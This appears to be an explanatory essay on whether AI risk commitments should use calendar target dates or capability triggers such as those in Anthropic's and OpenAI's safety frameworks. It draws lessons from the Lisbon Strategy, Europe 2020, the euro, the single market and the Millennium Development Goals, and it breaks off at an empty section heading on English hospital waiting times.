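# Target dates or capability triggers for AI governance

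## What a target date and a capability trigger each commit someone to

Governments and companies that promise to manage AI risks must decide when the promise falls due. Some set a target date, a calendar day by which they must do something. Others set a technical milestone, an observable technical fact that starts or ends an obligation. The most discussed milestone is the capability trigger, also called a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability that requires a stated response once a model reaches it. Either form can lead to follow-through, which means doing what was promised, to the promised standard and because of the promise. It can also lead to paper compliance, which means meeting the wording of the promise, for instance by filing a plan, without making the change the promise was for.

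The European Union made one of the best-known dated promises in March 2000, when its heads of government met in Lisbon. They gave the Union ten years to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world". The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) set numerical targets for parts of this Lisbon Strategy, including raising the employment rate from an average of 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010.

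Anthropic, an American AI developer, committed to a capability trigger in September 2023. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to add specified safeguards once a model could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and to pause training or delay release if those safeguards were not ready. A later version defines the capability more specifically as being able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model can do this, Anthropic must strengthen its protections against both misuse and theft of the model.

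Promises of this second kind are called "if-then commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in full in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying its work if necessary. His example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "tripwire" is a model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep the model. Three companies had published detailed policies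 along these lines when Karnofsky wrote, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats if-then commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks.

### Models, evaluations and compute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, so developers have to test a new model to learn what it can do. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, which is why safeguards cover theft as well as misuse.

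Such a test is a capability evaluation. The ideal one for Karnofsky's tripwire would compare how often novices with the model and novices without it produced a weapon in a laboratory, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, which are slow and expensive, or sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the usual choice in 2024. Answering the questions is easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing does not show that a model is near it. Even a failure can mislead if the testers did not get the model's best performance.

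Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is much easier to measure. The two best-known thresholds, as given in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), are 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU law presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. Compute is only a stand-in for ability, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training, when it is working on a task. The paper proposes keeping them as a first screen for models that may be highly capable.

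### The five parts of a commitment

A reader can analyze any commitment by asking what starts it, what the promiser must do, who does the measuring, who may change the commitment, and what happens if the promiser fails.

| Part | Lisbon Strategy, 2000 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The decision itself, with 2010 as the deadline | A test result showing that a model is close to a stated dangerous ability |
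| What the promiser must do | Bring employment close to 70%, among many other goals | Secure the weights before training further; withstand expert attempts at misuse before release |
| Who measures | The European Commission, in a yearly report on agreed indicators | Anthropic, after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months |
| Who may change it | The heads of government who made it | Anthropic's board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
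| What failure costs | No stated penalty | No outside penalty; the company must hold back its own model |

A capability trigger can't take effect for an ability that the policy doesn't list. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on the same hacking exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber ability, so the result triggered nothing in it.

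The two promises in the table also differ in how much control the promiser has over the result. A government only partly controls an employment rate, which also depends on events such as recessions. A company can install a filter or lock down its weights whenever it chooses to pay for it, although Anthropic warned in 2023 that some of its higher safety levels might need research breakthroughs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of duty. A model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats must have safeguards before outside users get it. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and nobody had yet specified them when the framework was published.

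In both of the table's examples, the people bound by the promise can also rewrite it. This is useful in a young field, and Anthropic said from the start that it would revise its policy as it learned. But the timing of a revision can make its purpose unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model had neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. A revision at such a moment may be an honest correction or a retreat, and an outsider needs to compare the old and new texts to judge. Some promises openly allow retreat through an escape clause. Karnofsky suggested one for the case where a rival that ignores the commitment is close to building more capable models. Anthropic's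 2023 text allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, after consultation with governments.

Failure had few consequences in either case. The Lisbon governments relied on common targets, national reports and peer pressure, without legal penalties, an approach they called the open method of coordination. Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as a voluntary framework. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would have to follow. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved to a similar position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development.

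### Capability triggers and readiness conditions

People who favour "milestones over dates" may mean either of two kinds of technical milestone. A capability trigger starts an obligation when AI reaches a dangerous capability, while a readiness condition starts it only when the tools for meeting it exist, such as technical standards or reliable tests. Karnofsky's primer contains both. His tripwire is a capability trigger, but his timetable for regulation is a readiness condition, since he thought policymakers could write binding rules once the relevant practices were mature enough for formal standards, perhaps two years or so later.

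A capability trigger and a readiness condition can start a duty at very different times. Suppose that a model gains a dangerous ability in March and that the standard for testing its safeguards appears the following January. Under a capability trigger, the duty begins in March, and the developer must improvise safeguards or withhold the model. A readiness condition delays the duty until January, so the developer may sell the model for ten months without being bound by it. If the standard comes first, the readiness condition binds developers whose models are still harmless. It also gives an industry that helps write the standard a reason to write it slowly.

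When safeguards lag behind a model's capabilities, the developer can avoid a gap in protection by delaying the product instead of the duty to have safeguards in place. This costs the developer sales, but it spares everyone else the risk they would bear if the duty were delayed. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause worked this way, at least on paper, and a recent decision by the company follows the same logic. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

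### The case for each

The case for dates is that they help people plan and are easy to check. A ministry can budget for a known day, a company can hire for it and a legislature can work back from it, all without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Anyone can see when the day has passed. AI companies use dates too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards that would match the combined efforts of its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October. Outsiders can check that this date is before the deadline, but they depend on the company's own comparison to judge the quality of the method.

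The case for triggers is that nobody can forecast AI progress well enough to choose the right date. A date set too late leaves people unprotected when the dangerous ability appears, and one set far too early wastes effort on models that could do no great harm. A trigger requires safeguards when the ability appears, whenever that is. It also allows people who disagree about the future to sign the same text, which Karnofsky considered one of its main attractions. Those who think the danger is imminent expect safeguards soon, and those who think it is remote expect to do little more than some testing.

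This argument assumes that someone can tell when a model has reached the trigger. Unlike the arrival of a target date, that can be disputed, and it has become harder to judge. Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than the company would like.

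In practice the two forms overlap. A company that expects to reach a trigger in a certain number of years has to schedule its security work to match, which gives it a working deadline. Anthropic's trigger-based policy also included a fixed three-month interval for testing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, recommends that every AI governance document list the events that would make it out of date, a fixed interval after which review is due even if none has occurred, and the person responsible for starting that review.

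### Four tests of follow-through

Four tests can help show which kind of promise works better: whether the promiser did what they promised, whether it happened sooner than the earlier trend implied, whether quality held up, and whether a miss had consequences for the promiser.

Much paper compliance fails because the promiser has not done what they promised. A national plan for raising employment does not by itself create jobs, and a published safety framework does not protect a model until its safeguards are running. For a trigger, the order of events also matters, so a developer that promised to have safeguards in place before release does not fulfil that promise by adding them a month later.

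Comparing the result with the earlier trend helps show whether the promise made any difference. To go from 61% to 70% in ten years, European employment had to rise by 0.9 percentage points a year. If it had already been rising by half a point a year (an invented figure), it would have reached 66% by 2010 without the strategy, and the promise could account only for any rise beyond that. Even that extra rise might come from an economic boom. Triggers are harder to judge this way because a new ability has no earlier trend in safeguards to compare against. The nearest substitute is a comparison with a similar developer that lacks the trigger. The two models of April 2026 offer a rough comparison of this kind, although OpenAI and Anthropic differ in many other ways.

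Quality can suffer when someone rushes to meet the terms of a commitment. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the delay let its teams elicit the model's abilities more fully and produced better tests. Finishing on time might have complied better with the policy but revealed less about the model. The company also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. That was a more serious shortfall than the three-day delay, and checking whether deadlines were met would not reveal it.

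Missing a commitment may lead to a fine, a delayed product or public embarrassment. The late evaluations had almost no consequences for Anthropic, which reported the lapse, judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. That may well have been the right interval, but the miss led to a looser promise, and outsiders know about the miss only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

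## Checking whether a date changed anything: the Lisbon Strategy

The Lisbon Strategy suits these four tests because its deadline has long passed and the EU measured progress on its main targets throughout. Its headline goal, for the EU to become the most competitive and dynamic economy in the world, is little help in judging it because nobody had agreed what that meant. The two main targets were 70% of working-age people in employment and research and development spending of 3% of GDP, both by 2010.

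The employment target dates from Lisbon, where EU leaders promised to come "as close as possible" to 70%. They added the research target two years later, at a summit in Barcelona, and worded it just as loosely. According to the extract printed in Times Higher Education's *Research and frontier technologies, education* (2002), they agreed to raise spending "with the aim of approaching 3%" and expected business to supply two-thirds of the new money. A government could therefore fall well short of either number and still claim to have kept its promise.

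The European Council also set dates for many smaller tasks. It called for internet access in every school and a Community patent (a single patent valid across the EU) by the end of 2001, and a finished plan for integrating financial markets by 2005. Governments had far more control over these tasks than over how many people had jobs, so the tasks are a useful check on the excuses that came later.

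### How the open method of coordination worked

The EU had built much of the 1992 single market programme through its own laws, but it could not simply legislate for higher employment, because national governments controlled labour rules, pensions, schools and most research budgets. EU leaders instead used the open method of coordination. They would agree on common guidelines, with timetables for the short, medium and long term, and choose indicators so that each country could compare itself with the best performers. Each government would turn the guidelines into national targets and measures that suited its circumstances. Governments would then review one another's results through a yearly report from the European Commission (the EU's executive body) and a summit every spring.

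Suppose a country had few women in work. The common guideline would call for more, and the indicator would show that a neighbour with cheap childcare did much better. The government would then add childcare to its national plan, partly because the comparison was embarrassing and partly because it had learned from the neighbour. Women's employment would rise only if the government also passed the law and paid for the nurseries, and if mothers wanted the jobs on offer; otherwise, the plan would be compliance only on paper.

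Peer pressure of this kind suits some problems better than others. *Last exit to Lisbon* (Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, 2006) distinguished two reasons for governments to coordinate. The benefits of research spread across borders, so a country acting alone has too little reason to pay for it. The benefits of higher employment mostly stay at home, so a government already has good reason to pursue it but may not know which reforms work. On this argument, published comparisons might be enough to help with jobs, while research would need a firmer joint commitment.

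### The halfway review

By 2004 the strategy was in trouble, and EU leaders asked for an independent review. The High Level Group chaired by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, published it that November as *Facing the challenge* (2004). The group acknowledged that the collapse of the technology bubble and the slowdown after it had made the goals harder to reach, but it put much of the blame on governments for overloading the agenda, coordinating poorly and showing too little political will. It wrote that "Lisbon is about everything and thus about nothing" and that sharing responsibility among everybody had left no one responsible.

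The group especially criticised how the EU measured progress. Officials had attached more than a hundred indicators to the strategy, so almost every country could expect to come first on something, and none felt much pressure to improve. The group proposed a public league table of all 25 members on just 14 indicators, with praise for the best and criticism for the worst. It also wanted each government to debate a national programme with its parliament, and the EU to spend more of its budget on the strategy's priorities.

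The group rejected moving the deadline, arguing that a later date would imply that the situation had become less urgent. That is reasonable, but a date can also lose its force when nobody believes in it. The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) later acknowledged that some countries had started above the common targets, while others faced targets that looked unrealistic in the time available. Neither set of countries had much reason to hurry, because a common deadline puts the most pressure on those just short of the target.

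The European Commission accepted most of the diagnosis in *Working together for growth and jobs* (2005), conceding that the existing process "generates much paper, but little action". It narrowed the strategy to growth and employment, asked every government for one national programme and one progress report, and suggested that each appoint a "Mr or Ms Lisbon" to take charge. It also shifted from group reviews of individual policies towards one-to-one talks with each government.

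But the Commission dropped the league table. According to Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, the large countries, above all France and Germany, had probably made clear that they did not want it. *Gemengde reacties op rapport-Kok inzake toestand van "Lissabon"*, a news report on leaders' reactions to the review, mentions that the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had reportedly called naming and shaming "political suicide". The economist Charles Wyplosz, writing on VoxEU in early 2010, recalled that the Commission's first reports had been precise and pointed until heads of government found them embarrassing and asked for more diplomacy. Peer pressure was the system's only sanction, and the governments subject to it could weaken it.

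National governments, voting in the Council, also rejected a budget proposal that would have supported the strategy by substantially increasing EU funding for research. Only the national programmes survived from the review's three main ideas for getting governments to carry out the strategy.

### Did employment rise faster?

In its 2010 evaluation, the Commission put the employment rate at 62% in 2000 and 66% in 2008, before the financial crisis pushed it down again. The rate rose by 0.5 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2008, less than the 0.8 needed to get from 62% to 70% in ten years. Even without the crisis, a continued rise of 0.5 points a year would have brought it to only 67% by 2010. (The 61% that leaders quoted in Lisbon came from the statistics available at the time, when the EU had fifteen members, while the later figures cover 27.)

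Compared with the years just before Lisbon, there is little sign that the strategy helped. According to *The European Employment Strategy*, the employment rate rose from around 60% at the time of the EU's Amsterdam summit in 1997 to over 64% in 2001, then stalled as the economy slowed. The rise was about one percentage point a year, and most of it came before any Lisbon reform could have taken effect. If that pace had lasted, the EU would have passed the 70% target before 2010 without the strategy. The leaders in Lisbon set their targets during a boom, with what they called the "best macro-economic outlook for a generation".

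Another comparison is with rich countries outside the EU. Statistics Canada's *Employment rates, by selected countries* covers the decade to 2007, and the OECD (2007) gives yearly figures for Australia from 1992.

| Place and period | Change in employment rate | Points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1997–2001 | about 60% to over 64% | about 1.0 | *The European Employment Strategy* |
| EU, 2000–2008 | 62% to 66% | 0.5 | European Commission |
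| Pace needed for the target, 2000–2010 | 62% to 70% | 0.8 | Calculated from the target |
| Australia, 1992–2000 | 64.9% to 69.3% | 0.55 | OECD |
| Canada, 1997–2007 | up 4.6 points | 0.46 | Statistics Canada |
| United States, 1997–2007 | down 0.8 points | −0.08 | Statistics Canada |
| Japan, 1997–2007 | down 3.4 points | −0.34 | Statistics Canada |

Europe did well compared with the United States or Japan, but Canada and Australia did about as well without a Lisbon Strategy. The periods and definitions differ, so small gaps mean little. Within the EU, Sweden and Italy gained about as much as Canada over the same decade, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom gained only one to three points. All five had signed up to the same target and deadline, which suggests that national conditions mattered much more than the date.

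The Commission was more positive. It argued that employment had risen for too long for the business cycle to be the only cause, and that wages had stayed moderate during the upturn, as one would expect if reforms had made it easier to fill jobs. It also pointed to unemployment, which fell to almost 7% "following decades in double digits". That comparison is misleading, at least for the older members. *The European Employment Strategy* reports that their unemployment rate rose from 7.7% in 2001 to 9.0% by the end of 2004, so part of the later fall only reversed this rise.

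The Commission's figure of 18 million new jobs needs similar care, because the number of jobs tends to grow with the population. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that between 1997 and 2007 the number of people in work grew by 1.4% a year in the fifteen older EU countries and by 1.2% a year in the United States. Yet the share of Americans in work fell over the same decade.

The best evidence for an effect comes from the employment rates of women and older workers. By 2008, 59.1% of women were in work, close to the 2010 target of 60%, and the rate for people aged 55 to 64 had reached 45.6% against a target of 50%. Both rates had risen more than the overall rate. Governments had been trying to influence these groups directly, through childcare, pensions and rules on early retirement. But women's employment was also rising for reasons unrelated to Lisbon, such as better education and changing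 attitudes to working mothers, and the overall figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the strategy.

### Research spending barely moved

Research spending rose from 1.82% of GDP in 2000 to 1.9% in 2008, according to the main text of the Commission's evaluation, though an annex gives the 2000 figure as 1.85%. From either starting point, spending rose by about 0.01 percentage points a year, while reaching 3% by 2010 required about 0.12. The European Commission (2005) had warned that spending was close to stagnation and heading for 2.2% by 2010, but over the next three years spending grew even more slowly than that projection implied.

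The gain was so small that the target can have had almost no effect, unless spending would otherwise have fallen. The gap with competitors did not close either. When leaders adopted the target, Agence Europe's *eu/barcelona summit/research* (2002) put European spending at 1.9% of GDP, compared with 2.6% in the United States and almost 3% in Japan. Six years later the European figure was still 1.9%. The countries that joined in between generally spent less, which lowered the average, but the older members were not on course for 3% either, and only two of them were above it in 2004.

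In 20 countries, research did take a larger share of government spending in 2007 than in 2000. The target was missed mainly because companies did not do the same. The leaders had counted on companies for two-thirds of the new money, but governments could not order them to spend it.

The target also made little sense for individual countries. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir pointed out that Finland already spent 3.5% of GDP on research and Malta 0.3%, and asked whether each should spend more or less. In the United States, spending exceeded 5% in Maryland and Massachusetts but was as low as 0.5% in Louisiana. Research may well do more good when it is concentrated in a few places, so a government spending far less had a good reason not to aim for 3%. Someone still had to pay for the EU-wide increase, but no government had agreed to a particular share.

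### Why Europe missed the targets

Of the explanations for the missed targets, the financial crisis is the easiest to reject. The crisis pushed employment down after 2008, but by then the EU needed to raise its employment rate by four more percentage points in two years, after taking eight years to gain the previous four. Kok's group had warned in 2004 that the employment target was at risk. Research spending had been flat throughout.

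Lack of control explains more, since the slowdown that began soon after the Lisbon summit plainly held back job creation. But governments also missed deadlines for things they could decide regardless of the economy. They had promised a Community patent by the end of 2001, but in February 2010 the Commission reported that the Council still had not agreed on one. Governments were also late in writing EU single-market laws into national law, which they were legally required to do. By 2005, long after the deadlines had passed, some countries' telecoms, energy and transport markets were, in the Commission's words, "open only on paper".

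Those late laws also complicate the argument that Lisbon failed because it had no penalties. The Commission could take governments to court over EU laws, and many were late anyway. Penalties that come slowly, or that a government thinks it can tolerate, may not change much. Still, having no penalties must have made the voluntary parts of the strategy easier to neglect, especially once governments had also softened the public criticism.

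The overloaded agenda was a problem, and the 2005 relaunch is a rough test of how much it mattered. The Commission cut the list of priorities, and Europe added about 9.5 million jobs over the next three years. But economic growth had also reached about 3% a year, and research spending hardly responded to the new focus. A shorter list may have helped, but it did not make up for a lack of money and willing companies.

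A more specific task had better results. Leaders aimed to cut the time needed to start a company to one week. By 2010 the average time was eight days, the average cost had fallen to €417, and 18 countries had opened one-stop shops where founders could complete the formalities. Governments controlled the procedure, could copy one another's one-stop shops and could measure how long registration took. But the achievement was modest, since a company registered in a week may still struggle to find customers or a loan.

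Many reviewers concluded that the strategy lacked national "ownership", meaning that governments did not treat the goals as their own. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir looked for signs of ownership after the relaunch. Only 11 of 25 governments had appointed a Mr or Ms Lisbon at government level, and most of the others had left the work to civil servants. Nine had not involved their parliaments even at committee level. Eighteen gave no indication of how they would follow up their programmes. On Pisani-Ferry and Sapir's overall scale, the six largest countries averaged 4.7 out of 12 and the other nineteen averaged 6.1. They made this assessment before the programmes had had time to produce results, but it fits the view that many governments had filed a plan without much intention of being judged on it.

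However, blaming governments' inaction on a lack of ownership can be circular unless one can say why they were not committed. In this case the reasons were fairly clear. Voters did not know about the strategy, reforms hurt groups that could organize against them, and a government that ignored its plan lost nothing. Wyplosz makes the last two points forcefully in his VoxEU essay. He argues that leaders had ended up congratulating one another instead of applying peer pressure, and that it was an illusion to think heads of government would defy their own voters because a fellow leader disapproved.

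### Reform, learning or just reporting

Wyplosz considered the strategy worse than useless because he thought it had created a new bureaucracy and distracted leaders from narrower projects on which they might have made progress. Sweden's prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt, had also declared it a failure. The Commission thought that verdict "too simplistic". It concluded that the strategy had helped overall, even though the EU would miss both main targets, because governments now agreed on which reforms they needed and had carried out some of them.

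The Commission was evaluating a strategy that it had helped to run, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Its most telling criticism was that most countries had used the open method "as a reporting device rather than one of policy development". Its evidence was more mixed on the yearly recommendations to individual countries, which the EU introduced in 2007. Some governments used them to build support for reform at home, but in other countries they led to no political debate or effective follow-up. When the advice was vague, governments found it hard to know what to do.

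Governments did learn some things from one another. More than half of the member countries adopted innovation vouchers, which small firms can typically use to buy help from researchers. Governments also compared notes on pensions, health care and "flexicurity", the idea of protecting workers through training and support between jobs instead of protecting particular jobs. The Commission called flexicurity a success for the strategy but added that many of the measures still had to be put into practice. An outside evaluation of the research-policy version of the method, from 2008, similarly found that governments had learned from one another but had coordinated their policies only to a limited extent.

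It is hard to tell how much of this learning would have happened anyway. The OECD already published comparisons of its members' policies, and Pisani-Ferry and Sapir cite its tests of schoolchildren as a case where comparison alone had prompted reform. They thought the EU had a particular advantage because its members had similar institutions and goals, and because a government could present a difficult reform as part of a European commitment. The Commission also found that some governments had used the Lisbon "brand" to make unpopular reforms look more legitimate. But this works only where people care about the commitment. Soft coordination seems to have helped governments that already wanted to reform and to have had little effect on the others.

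The strategy's effect is hard to see in European averages. If a government passes a reform two years early because of a common target, that is a gain even if the EU as a whole misses the target. To find such gains, an evaluator would have to establish when ministers in each country first planned the reform, who opposed it and whether the European target changed anyone's mind. The Commission's evaluation gives examples of the strategy's influence but no consistent test of this kind, and the Commission admitted that it could not always show that reforms had caused the results.

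### Europe 2020

The Europe 2020 agenda replaced the Lisbon Strategy in June 2010 and continued its main themes (van Stolk, Hoorens and colleagues, 2011, *Life after Lisbon*). EU leaders kept the 3% research target and extended its deadline by ten years. They also set a new employment target of 75% for people aged 20 to 64 and added targets for emissions, energy, education and poverty.

They also tried to fix some of Lisbon's faults. Governments now set national targets, so Finland and Malta no longer had to aim for the same figure. From 2011 the Commission reviewed each country's budget and reform plans in a yearly cycle called the European Semester, which ended with recommendations to each government. New rules allowed fines for excessive deficits and serious economic imbalances, but not for missing the targets on jobs or research.

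The EU missed both targets again. The employment rate reached about 73% in 2019 and fell to about 72% in 2020, when the pandemic struck. Research spending was about 2.3% of GDP in 2020, better than under Lisbon but far from 3%. The EU also missed its target of reducing the number of people at risk of poverty by 20 million. It met its targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and expanding renewable energy. It also met both of its education targets, bringing early school leaving below 10% and raising the share of people in their early thirties who had completed higher education to at least 40%.

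Stronger surveillance does not explain this pattern well, since the European Semester covered employment and research as well as education. For climate and energy, the law is a more plausible explanation. An EU directive set every country a binding target for its share of renewable energy, and a trading system capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry. The Commission noted in 2010 that leaders had taken these decisions outside the Lisbon process. The recession also reduced emissions, as did the pandemic at the end of the period.

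Education is harder to explain, because its targets had no such law behind them. Governments run most schools, so they have more control over who stays in school than over how much companies spend on research. Young people also had less reason to leave school early when jobs were scarce. University attendance had been rising for years before 2010, which made the higher-education target easier to meet.

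The national targets that governments set for employment and research were too low to add up to the EU's targets of 75% and 3%. The EU would have missed both even if every country had met its own targets.

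## Deciding what must stand behind a date

The Lisbon Strategy had no penalties for missing its targets, so it is a poor guide to dates that people have stronger reasons to meet. In five other programmes, the people responsible had very different reasons to act on time.

| Programme | What was due, and when | What stood behind the date |
|---|---|---|
| European single market | About 280 laws by the end of 1992 | A voting rule that stopped any one country from blocking most of them |
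| Euro | Low deficits, debt, inflation and interest rates, in time for a launch in 1999 | Exclusion from the new currency |
| Millennium Development Goals | Large cuts in poverty, disease and early death by 2015 | Publicity and aid money |
| English hospital waits | A maximum wait that fell every year, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 in 2005 | Published ratings, and dismissal for some managers |
| US drug reviews | A decision on 90% of applications within a set number of months | Fees that helped pay the regulator's staff |

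### The single market: a list and a new voting rule

The single market programme aimed to let goods, services, people and money move freely between European countries. In June 1985 the European Commission turned this old ambition into a list of nearly 300 laws, later cut to about 280. Each had a timetable for the Commission to propose it and the Council to adopt it, so anyone could count how many had passed and how many were late.

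Governments wrote the target date of 31 December 1992 into the Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in July 1987, but added a declaration that the date would have no automatic legal effect. Before the treaty, one government could block almost any single market law. The treaty let the Council pass most of these laws by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no country could defeat alone, so a minister who disliked a draft had to bargain over its wording or risk losing. The Commission had also made agreement easier by asking ministers to settle only the essential safety requirements for many products and leaving the technical details to standards bodies.

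By the deadline the Council had adopted more than 90% of the laws on the list. Progress was slower on taxes and the free movement of people, where the treaty still required unanimity. Governments ended tax checks at borders on time only by agreeing on a "transitional" system of value added tax, which they meant to replace after 1996 but were still using decades later. The first seven countries did not drop passport checks until 1995, under a separate agreement. All these subjects had the same deadline, which suggests that the voting rule mattered more than the date. But governments had kept their vetoes on the subjects they cared about most, and those might have been slow under any rule.

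Most of the laws were directives, which take full effect only once each country has written them into its national law. Five years after the deadline, the average member country had still not done this for about 6% of single market directives. The Commission then began publishing a scoreboard that ranked the countries, and by the end of 2001 the backlog had fallen to about 2%. Kok's group wanted the same kind of league table for Lisbon. The scoreboard probably worked better for the single market because each government could clear its own backlog and the Commission could take the slowest to court.

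### The euro: a test with exclusion for those who failed

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 gave the single currency a long-stop date, meaning the latest day on which it would start. If governments had not chosen a date by the end of 1997, the currency would begin on 1 January 1999 with whichever countries qualified. To qualify, a country needed a budget deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and public debt that was either no more than 60% of GDP or falling towards that level fast enough. It also had to meet limits on inflation, long-term interest rates and exchange-rate movements.

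Under these rules, a government that did nothing would be left out and could not hold up the project. The average deficit across the 15 EU countries fell from about 6% of GDP in 1993 to 2.4% in 1997, and Italy cut its deficit from 6.7% to 2.7% between 1996 and 1997. In May 1998, EU leaders admitted eleven countries. Britain and Denmark had negotiated the right to stay out, and Sweden had chosen not to join the exchange-rate system that the test required. Greece, with a deficit of 4%, was the only country that wanted to join and could not.

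Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. Europe was recovering from a recession, and the United States moved from a federal deficit of almost 4% of GDP in 1993 to a surplus in 1998 without any treaty. But recovery alone can hardly explain why Italy's deficit fell by four points in one year, after its governments had run large deficits for decades.

Part of the improvement existed only in the accounts. France Télécom paid the French government 37.5 billion francs, nearly half a percent of GDP, to take over its staff pensions. The payment counted as income in 1997, although the state would be paying the pensions for decades, and France reported a deficit of exactly 3.0% that year. Italy raised a one-off "tax for Europe" and later refunded more than half of it. The German finance minister, Theo Waigel, tried to book a gain by revaluing the central bank's gold, but the bank objected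 publicly and he gave up the idea for 1997. Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of 1.8% for 1999. In 2004 revised figures put that deficit at 3.4%, above the limit.

EU leaders could also be somewhat lenient. Belgium and Italy both had debts of around 120% of GDP, twice the limit, and got in because their debts were falling. Excluding Belgium, a founding member of the Community, would have been very awkward.

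Once a country had joined the euro, it no longer had to fear exclusion. Under a separate pact, members could be fined if their deficits stayed above 3%, but only if other finance ministers voted for the penalty. When France and Germany broke the limit for several years running, ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them. Before 1999, a country that failed the 3% test would have stayed out by default, but enforcing the same limit on members required governments to punish their largest partners.

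### The Millennium Development Goals: faster progress without penalties

After world leaders met at the United Nations in 2000, the UN set goals for reducing poverty by 2015. They included halving the share of people in extreme poverty, cutting deaths among children under five by two-thirds, and beginning to reverse the spread of HIV. No one could punish a country for falling short. Most of the targets took 1990 as their starting point, so ten of the 25 years had passed before anyone adopted them, and progress made in the 1990s counted towards meeting them.

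Researchers therefore have to ask whether progress sped up after 2000. In *Change of Pace* (2017), McArthur and Rasmussen compared trends before and after the goals, and they updated the results in a 2018 journal article. The article uses three tests: how many countries sped up after 2000, whether the average country's rate of progress changed by more than chance would explain, and how many more lives were saved or improved than if the earlier trend had continued.

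To see how the last test works, suppose 100 of every 1,000 children in a country died before the age of five in 2000, and the rate had been falling by 2% a year. On that trend, it would reach about 74 by 2015. If it fell by 4% a year instead, it would reach about 54, a difference of 20 lives for every 1,000 births in that year. In The New Dawn's *Lessons From an Age of Progress*, John McArthur put the total of such differences across countries and years at roughly 25 million lives, mostly young children and people with HIV.

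Progress sped up on most of the indicators in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa, and these countries accounted for much of the world's acceleration, according to Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*. Middle-income countries typically made larger total gains, but these include whatever progress they would have made if their earlier trends had continued.

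The world met the target of halving extreme poverty early, but much of the fall happened in China, where rapid growth had begun two decades before the goals. The world missed the target of cutting child deaths by two-thirds, but they still fell by a little over half, and the yearly rate of decline roughly doubled after 2000. The goals may well have done more good on child deaths than on poverty, even though the world met only the poverty target.

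Even the faster decline in deaths has other possible causes. Governments and donors launched a vaccine alliance in 2000, a global fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in 2002, and a large American AIDS programme in 2003. HIV drug prices collapsed in the same period, after Indian manufacturers began selling generic versions. The goals helped campaigners ask for money, but they had been asking before. Effective HIV treatment was also so new in the 1990s that the earlier trend is not much of a guide to what would have happened without the goals. *Change of pace* warns that cause and effect are hard to discern. The 25 million figure estimates how many lives the faster progress saved, but nobody has shown how many of them depended on the goals.

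A narrower target from the same period was also missed. In 2003 the World Health Organization aimed to have three million people in poorer countries on HIV treatment by the end of 2005. The number rose from about 400,000 to 1.3 million by the deadline and reached three million two years late. Neither target carried penalties, but this one seems to have worked better than the one for European research spending, perhaps because donors had paid for drugs and clinics that governments could use.

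### English hospitals: the same targets with and without consequences

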